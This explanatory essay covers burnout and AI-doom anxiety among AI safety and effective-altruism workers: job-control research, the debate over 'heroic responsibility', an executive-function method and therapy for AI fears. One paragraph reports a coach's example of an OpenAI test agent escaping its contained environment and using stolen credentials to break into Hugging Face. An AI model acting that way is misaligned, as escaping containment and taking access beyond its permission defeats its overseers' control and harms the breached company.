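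The best evidence comes from studies that follow workers over time, because people who are already exhausted may describe their jobs as worse than they are. *A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* (Aronsson and colleagues, 2017) assessed 25 studies with follow-ups of one to five years. It found moderately strong evidence that control protects people from emotional exhaustion and that a lack of support at work makes it more likely. The evidence on workload, reward and job insecurity was more limited. These grades reflect confidence in the evidence, so they don't show that control has a bigger effect than workload. Maslach and her co-authors had concluded that workload and time pressure were strongly and consistently related to burnout, especially exhaustion.

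Sasi says that responsibility wears people down when they lack power. This implies both that low control is harmful and that enough power would make a heavy responsibility bearable. Häusser, Mojzisch and colleagues (2010) tested Karasek's version of the second idea in *Ten Years On*, a review of 83 studies. High demands and low control each tended to go with worse wellbeing, but there was only weak evidence that control protects people from the effects of high demands.

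The research supports lack of control as one important cause of burnout among several, but it gives no good reason to treat hours and workload as less important. An overworked researcher who gains more authority will probably feel better, but may still need to work less.

### The case for heroic responsibility, and against it

Strohl had also asked someone to say what was good about taking so much responsibility. The rationality community calls this attitude heroic responsibility, a phrase from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel that means acting as though no one else will make sure the needed thing gets done. Sasi called himself "a huge proponent" of it and replied with a numbered defence.

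He wrote that people are capable of much more than society teaches them to attempt, and that some of the largest problems will go unsolved unless somebody devotes a large part of their life to them. Most of the people history admires did this, often sacrificing a great deal. Heroic responsibility also gives people a kind of power, because it leads them to look for solutions they would otherwise have missed. He said he would never tell someone not to feel it for something they care about, and that it would be hypocritical of him to try.

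He warned that people shouldn't take heroic responsibility for things they merely feel pressured to value, which is close to Strohl's own point. He added that most heroes did not have happy endings, and that for each one we remember, many others took on a great problem and achieved nothing. He also warned that people who haven't accepted failure as a normal part of learning are more likely to break. Strohl appreciated the reply and was still thinking it over. His reply explained why the attitude is worth keeping but left the question of mechanism open.

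EA Forum users later debated whether the attitude does more good than harm. A speaker at a retreat for organisers of EA university groups had urged the movement to recover its heroic responsibility and ambition, while ruling out violence and remembering the lessons of FTX. FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to EA causes. Its collapse in 2022 led to his conviction for fraud.

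One reader often felt heroic responsibility himself but didn't want to encourage it, because he thought its record was bad even without FTX. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, he wrote, they solve all of it. If each of them tries to solve the whole problem and manages 0.01%, then 99% of it remains. He also expected such people to:

- leave useful jobs because they couldn't see how those jobs would solve everything
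- cut corners that turn out to matter
- neglect management, operations and maintenance
- talk themselves into long shots by putting the chance of success at 1% when it is really 0.0001%.

The speaker replied that taking too little responsibility has done far more damage, which people overlook because it consists of things nobody did. For example, billionaires could do much more about poverty. He had never heard of anyone leaving a valuable job because it wouldn't solve everything. He thought the dispute depended on how well the future will go by default and how easy it is to do good without causing harm. He was pessimistic about the default but fairly optimistic that people can do good without causing harm if they stick to common-sense ethics.

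The critic then said his advice was only for people in EA, and agreed that the wider world would benefit from thinking more as they do. That removes much of the disagreement, since a billionaire who ignores poverty and a researcher who can't take a Sunday off need opposite advice. Neither man had much evidence about the researcher's case. The critic's percentages were illustrations, and the speaker relied on admired examples such as Oskar Schindler. As Sasi pointed out, the people who tried and failed are mostly invisible, so a list of heroes can't show how often heroic responsibility works.

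In Sasi's interview, John recalled the end of *Schindler's List*, where Schindler, who has rescued many people, breaks down because he could have sold his ring and saved more. John said he often hears the same tone from people who have devoted their lives to a cause. In that scene, heroic responsibility leaves Schindler unable to feel that he did enough, whatever it did for the people he rescued.

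### Widening responsibility slowly

Sasi wholeheartedly recommends heroic responsibility for a person's own life and surroundings. When the problem is the whole world, he recommends adopting that perspective only for a while, to work out the best thing to do. He thinks nobody should believe they are solely responsible for the result, because the world is very large and full of people who won't cooperate even with someone who does everything right.

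Sasi recommends that people expand their responsibility slowly and gently, as they discover resources and connections they didn't know they had. Emil might begin with his own evaluation and later take charge of a small team. Once he knows people at other companies, he might try to get them to adopt the same tests. At each stage he would be responsible for roughly what he can influence. Sasi warns against jumping straight to doing everything possible, as fast as possible, to save the world. He says he has seen this go badly for people, but gives no cases or numbers.

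Gradual growth addresses the critic's first complaint, that people take on too much. It does less to prevent cut corners and bad bets, because people can take reckless risks in small jobs too. It also assumes there is time to grow, and someone who expects superintelligence in two years may think there isn't. This is easier for Sasi to overlook because he is indifferent to timelines. Still, if recovery takes as long as Strohl says, someone who burns out after eighteen months could be unable to work for the rest of the decade, so rushing would help only if those eighteen months were the decisive ones.

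### Why rest may not be enough

If Sasi is right, a holiday won't cure burnout, because the person comes back to the same responsibilities with no more power than before. *You're not burning out because you're tired* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that some people can work 70 hours a week without burning out because the work gives them meaning, autonomy and a sense of accomplishment, while others burn out on 35. When a job takes more than it gives, most people try to fix it and then leave, but the ones who burn out badly feel they can't leave.

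Money or dependants keep some of them from leaving, but Sasi thinks that in EA, beliefs and identity do so more often. People who feel heroic responsibility see the problem as theirs to solve, and they may think staying is so valuable that no personal sacrifice seems too great. When colleagues ask "What would we do without you?", leaving feels like a betrayal. Behind all this is a habit of trusting clever arguments over their own distress, which often began before they had any contact with EA.

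Sasi spent about two years in a job that kept getting a little better and then worse. One day at the office he meant to start work and found he couldn't. For some time afterwards he couldn't plan more than about a week ahead, and he passed the days with chess, YouTube and video games. He doesn't dismiss holidays and exercise, but he thinks people who treat burnout as a lack of rest will recover just enough to return to whatever drained them.

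This account draws on one person's experience and on conversations with others who seemed to be heading the same way. Sasi thinks heroic responsibility exhausts people by leading them to take on too much. In this account, it also keeps them from leaving once they are exhausted, which Sasi doesn't mention. Someone in that position needs to hand back some responsibility, so advice about taking on more doesn't help. The author suggests asking superiors to plan for one's departure, since even a chief executive has a board whose job is to know what would happen next. A commenter, Becca Darr, added that people feel trapped partly because they see only two choices, carrying on as before or quitting. She asks them to find one concrete change instead, such as renegotiating what the job covers.

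## What does he suggest to people who want to act or need help?

Sasi says little about what people should do once they have settled on a manageable share of responsibility, and refers them to those who know more. He has thought much harder about why people don't follow through on their decisions, and about how much a therapist can help.

### Choosing what to work on

Sasi thinks AI risk is still neglected, but not in ways everyone can help with. He thinks the field mostly needs people with the technical skills for work such as mechanistic interpretability, philosophers with a grounding in computer science and mathematics, good communicators, and people willing to go into politics. He values communicators because researchers and the general public need to reach some agreement about what AI is. He admits he is no expert on this. He hasn't found an obvious way to do more himself, though he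 says he would probably put his Pokémon serial on hold if somebody showed him one.

Career advisers would keep most of Sasi's list and add to it. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, about his new book of career advice. Todd also recommends technical research, communication and policy. But when 80,000 Hours asked organisations which staff they most needed, many named operations staff, who manage, hire, keep the accounts and find offices. Sasi leaves out operations, so a worried accountant could read his list and wrongly conclude that they had nothing to contribute. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board, supports Todd. Leadership posts most often called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and research skills mattered little.

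Philosophy is the narrowest option on Sasi's list. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* recommends theoretical alignment research to people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science, which few philosophers have. Todd does think there is philosophical work to do on whether AI systems might be sentient.

Todd says people can move into many of these jobs within a couple of months. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and their accounts were less encouraging. They said organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hired mainly people who needed little supervision and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. The interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

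The psychotherapist who described Bella also describes Ezra, a graduate who applied to several AI safety organisations. They all turned him down, and he took an ordinary job to pay his bills. Someone in Ezra's position may think he isn't good enough, but the employers may just have had nobody free to train him.

Sasi warns that useful work won't feel like saving the world: "It's going to feel like work." An operations manager may spend a week negotiating an office lease. Still, Rodriguez reports that some people in Greenberg's survey became less anxious once they began doing something concrete, and Todd says he feels less stressed when he is doing his part. But work doesn't calm everyone, and many people in the same survey had thought about leaving.

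### When someone means to act and doesn't

Executive function is the skills people use to plan, start and finish an action. In *Procedural Executive Function*, a sequence of posts, Sasi divides deliberate action into steps so that people can find the one where they get stuck. He thinks this is more useful than telling them they lack willpower, which doesn't suggest what to change.

Sasi wrote the method for anyone who struggles to act on their intentions, not for AI safety workers in particular. It grew out of a project he ran with a collaborator, Gavin, for EA students who were struggling at university. *Off Road support for EAs struggling at uni* reports 74 replies to their survey, mostly from people who were struggling. They began pairing students to check on each other's progress, though they acknowledged having no particular evidence for this approach. They still planned to pilot coaching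 and evaluate the pairing scheme. Sasi's later posts give no outcome data either.

Before any of the steps, he asks whether people really want to do the task or only believe they do. He says they use much the same words for four different wishes:

- to do something
- to have it done, without wanting to do it
- to be the sort of person who does it
- to have other people see them as that sort of person.

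People can find a better source of motivation, or decide to drop the task, more easily if they know which wish they have. Sasi treats repeated failure to act as a possible sign that someone is on the wrong path. He similarly concluded from interviews with EA members who had left college that people decide better when they know their alternatives and understand what they want (*Off Road*, written as Daystar Eld, 2022).

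He also encourages people to question their "shoulds". One reader of the project's plans worried that EA would lose something beautiful if moral obligations stopped mattering. Sasi replied that "shoulds" come from outside, even when a person has absorbed them, whereas moral obligations come from within. That distinction is hard to apply, because someone who learned at 19, from friends they admired, that AI safety was the most important problem in the world may not be able to tell which they feel.

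If they still want to go ahead, they can look for the step that is stopping them.

| Step | How people get stuck | What Sasi suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and prioritising | The task doesn't appeal to them, or they can't picture how to do it | Find what makes it enjoyable or important, and picture the stages in between |
| Starting | The next action looks unclear or painful | Choose a smaller action and look for something good about it |
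| Self-monitoring | Their attention drifts and they don't notice | Check in calmly and often on what they are doing and why |
| Impulse control | They act on an urge before considering it | Take a moment to decide whether the urge suits their goals |
| Emotional control | The strongest feeling decides what they do | Acknowledge each feeling and imagine where acting on it would lead |
| Organisation | They don't know what comes next, so they look for a distraction | List concrete actions and people to ask, and have the tools ready |
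| Working memory | They have too much to keep in mind at once | Write it down and reduce distractions |
| Flexible thinking | They keep trying an approach that isn't working | Try another angle, ask someone or take a walk |

The order is approximate. Self-monitoring, impulse control and emotional control overlap, and someone can return to an earlier step several times during a long task.

### An overdue grant application

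Sasi doesn't discuss grant applications, so the following example is hypothetical. Farah, an independent alignment researcher, has been meaning for five weeks to apply for a grant that would fund another year of her work. The deadline is in ten days.

She starts with Sasi's opening question and finds that she doesn't want to write an application, but she does want to do the research and her savings are running out, which is reason enough to continue. If she had found that she mainly wanted people to see her as an independent researcher, she might have looked for a salaried job instead.

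Farah's first obstacle is planning. She can picture having the grant, but she has never seen a successful application, so she asks a former recipient to send her one. She has also been avoiding the thought of rejection. Sasi recommends following such thoughts through, on paper or with a friend, because people who avoid them also miss the reasons for going ahead. Farah writes down that a rejection would mean three months of contract programming, which she would dislike but could manage.

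Farah still doesn't open the form. Sasi thinks the mind weighs the reward it expects from a task against the effort and discomfort, so people tend to avoid tasks that are vague and painful. Farah decides only to open the form and fill in her name, and she thinks about how good it will feel to have begun. She also asks a friend to work beside her. Sasi suspects that company helps partly by making people feel safe, though fear of a partner's judgement can put some people off.

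Twenty minutes later she follows a link about a new AI model and loses an hour. She sets a soft chime to remind her to check what she is doing. Sasi prefers a gentle reminder because some people find frequent checks stressful. The next time she feels the urge to read the news, she notices it before she clicks and saves the article for lunch. She still gets up to make tea, because Sasi doesn't want people to block every impulse and thinks some people work better with regular interruptions.

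Then she reaches a box where she has to explain how her project will reduce existential risk. Everything she writes seems inadequate to the problem, and she wants to close the laptop. Sasi would have her acknowledge her dread, her boredom and her real interest in the research, and write herself the message she would send a friend in the same position. He warns that people who bully themselves into working often get good results for a while but tend to burn out eventually.

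Greenberg made the same point to 80,000 Hours, borrowing the phrase "dirty fuel" from a guest on his own podcast. He understands why people fear giving up self-criticism when it has always got them through their work. He suggests they experiment on small tasks first, perhaps by working with someone else or focusing on what interests them.

Farah's dread eases, but she drifts to her email because she doesn't know which section to write next. Sasi says some distractions are like a rock coming through the window, while others fill a vacuum when a person doesn't know what to do. Silencing her phone would prevent the first kind, but Farah needs a list of next steps: copy last year's budget, ask for a reference, draft the timeline. The budget requires her to consider her salary, computing costs and the funder's limits at once, so she puts them on one sheet. Sasi found little evidence that memory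 training improves executive function in people without a relevant diagnosis.

She still gets stuck on the box about existential risk, so she leaves it until last, explains the project aloud to a colleague and types up what she said.

Much of this advice is familiar, as Sasi acknowledges. He adds a method for helping people match the advice to the obstacle. Farah felt dread and also didn't know which section to write next, so neither reassurance nor a list of tasks would have been enough alone. Sasi also used the method on himself when he was slow to finish the sequence. His obstacles were mostly gaps in his knowledge, such as not knowing how to word a passage, because he doesn't really experience shame or anxiety about writing. His success is therefore little evidence that the method helps with the emotional step, where people with doom anxiety seem most likely to get stuck.

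### What can friends do, and what does a therapist add?

Sasi thinks most people would currently benefit from a good therapist, and that many men in particular lack friends they can rely on for emotional support. In his ideal world there would be hardly any therapists, because a good circle of friends would do most of what therapists do. People would still sometimes want a professional's expertise, a promise of confidentiality, or the view of someone outside their family and social circle. He doesn't want therapy to become paid friendship, so he thinks clients should find friends and eventually stop needing the therapist.

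Sasi, a therapist himself, thinks good therapists are rare because they need either to help with a wide range of problems or to know which ones they can't help with. Therapists get little reliable feedback on what they are doing wrong, so one who is excellent with grief may be poor with social anxiety and never find out. By the end of his graduate programme, Sasi hoped that half of his fellow students would never get a licence, although he thought most of the clinicians he later worked with for any length of time were good in some ways.

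Sasi also thinks the kind of therapy probably doesn't matter much if the client and therapist have no rapport, though he doesn't think rapport is enough. He likes cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a common and well-tested treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour, but he has seen therapists do it very badly. A therapist doesn't usually have to be cleverer than the client, but very introspective clients may have already worked through the obvious ideas and need someone who can follow the details.

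### Why AI fears are difficult to treat

People who are afraid of AI often fit that description. Greenberg explains the difficulty with a standard CBT exercise. A client is upset because a friend hasn't replied to a message, and the therapist uncovers the thought behind the distress, "my friend doesn't like me any more". They go through the evidence for and against it, and the client often feels better because the thought was exaggerated.

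Greenberg thinks the exercise is unhelpful for most people who fear existential risk, because they have already spent a long time on the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. A therapist who keeps asking them to reconsider can seem not to be listening. Bella felt that even her therapist didn't understand her. Her case is an anonymised and altered example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

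Some therapists don't understand a client's concern well enough to disagree with it. One LessWrong user gave up after two sessions of blank looks. In 2026 a coach who works with people in AI safety wrote on the EA Forum that clients may use most of a session explaining why greater computing power matters or what an AI agent is before they can talk about how they feel. Friends may need the same 20-minute introduction, or they may immediately reassure the person that somebody must have things under control.

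The coach gives an example from July, when an OpenAI test agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To people already worried about containment, this looked like a hypothetical danger becoming real. The coach says that outside the field, the news covered it briefly and life went on. Some AI safety workers also expect ridicule if they raise the subject.

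The coach disclosed a professional interest in the problem, knew of no study of it, and reasoned largely from research on climate scientists. People who seek coaching may also have unusually few others to talk to. Still, a therapist's lack of background knowledge is easier to fix than most obstacles in therapy, since a client could send two pages on the subject before the first appointment.

The therapist can also help without settling how dangerous AI is. Rodriguez cautions that neither she nor Greenberg is an expert on how existential risk affects mental health, but one of Greenberg's exercises may help. He asks people to imagine a magic dial that controls how much fear they feel. Some patients resist therapy because they believe some fear is appropriate and think the therapist wants to turn the dial to zero. Rodriguez wouldn't choose zero either, but she would turn hers well down. A client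 and a therapist can agree to turn the dial down even if one thinks the risk is 50% and the other thinks it is 1%.

They can also look at what the client does about the fear. Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of it. The friend constantly checks the forecast and cancels if the weather looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe if he checks constantly and the weather is perfect. Greenberg thinks compulsively reading AI news keeps people afraid in a similar way. Rodriguez pointed out that flying, unlike existential risks, really is fairly safe, but agreed that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg suggests choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. For general news, he subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day.

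### When the therapist shares the belief

A client would have much less to explain to a therapist who already expects catastrophe, but that therapist might be less likely to question the client's predictions. Suppose Bella puts the chance of extinction within five years at 95%. Her first therapist was wrong to dismiss her fear, but her estimate may still be too high, and Ruby warned that depression can make people's predictions gloomier. A therapist who hears similar numbers from friends every week might not think to ask how she arrived at hers. Greenberg says anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and a client may need to hear that from someone who takes the danger seriously.

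When Sasi and Gavin planned their student project, they had a related concern that students who got support from EA members might stay in the movement because they depended on that help or didn't want to disappoint a kind helper. Gavin preferred to solve this by paying for helpers from outside EA. An outsider might also find it easier to suggest that a client in AI safety leave the field.

Sasi also says that AI therapists could be very good if they are developed properly and keep a professional relationship with the client, though he worries about their being available at every hour. A chatbot wouldn't need two pages explaining alignment, but one that tended to agree with its users could fail to question a distorted estimate as easily as a sympathetic human could.

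The objection applies to Sasi too, since he shares the belief and has little patience with people who are less worried. He habitually asks whether doom is causing the distress or feeding an older problem, which is a partial safeguard. That question could uncover a depression that began before the client had heard of AI, but it wouldn't test whether Bella's 95% is a reasonable estimate. To test that, her therapist would have to ask what she based the number on and whether it rises in weeks when she sleeps badly.
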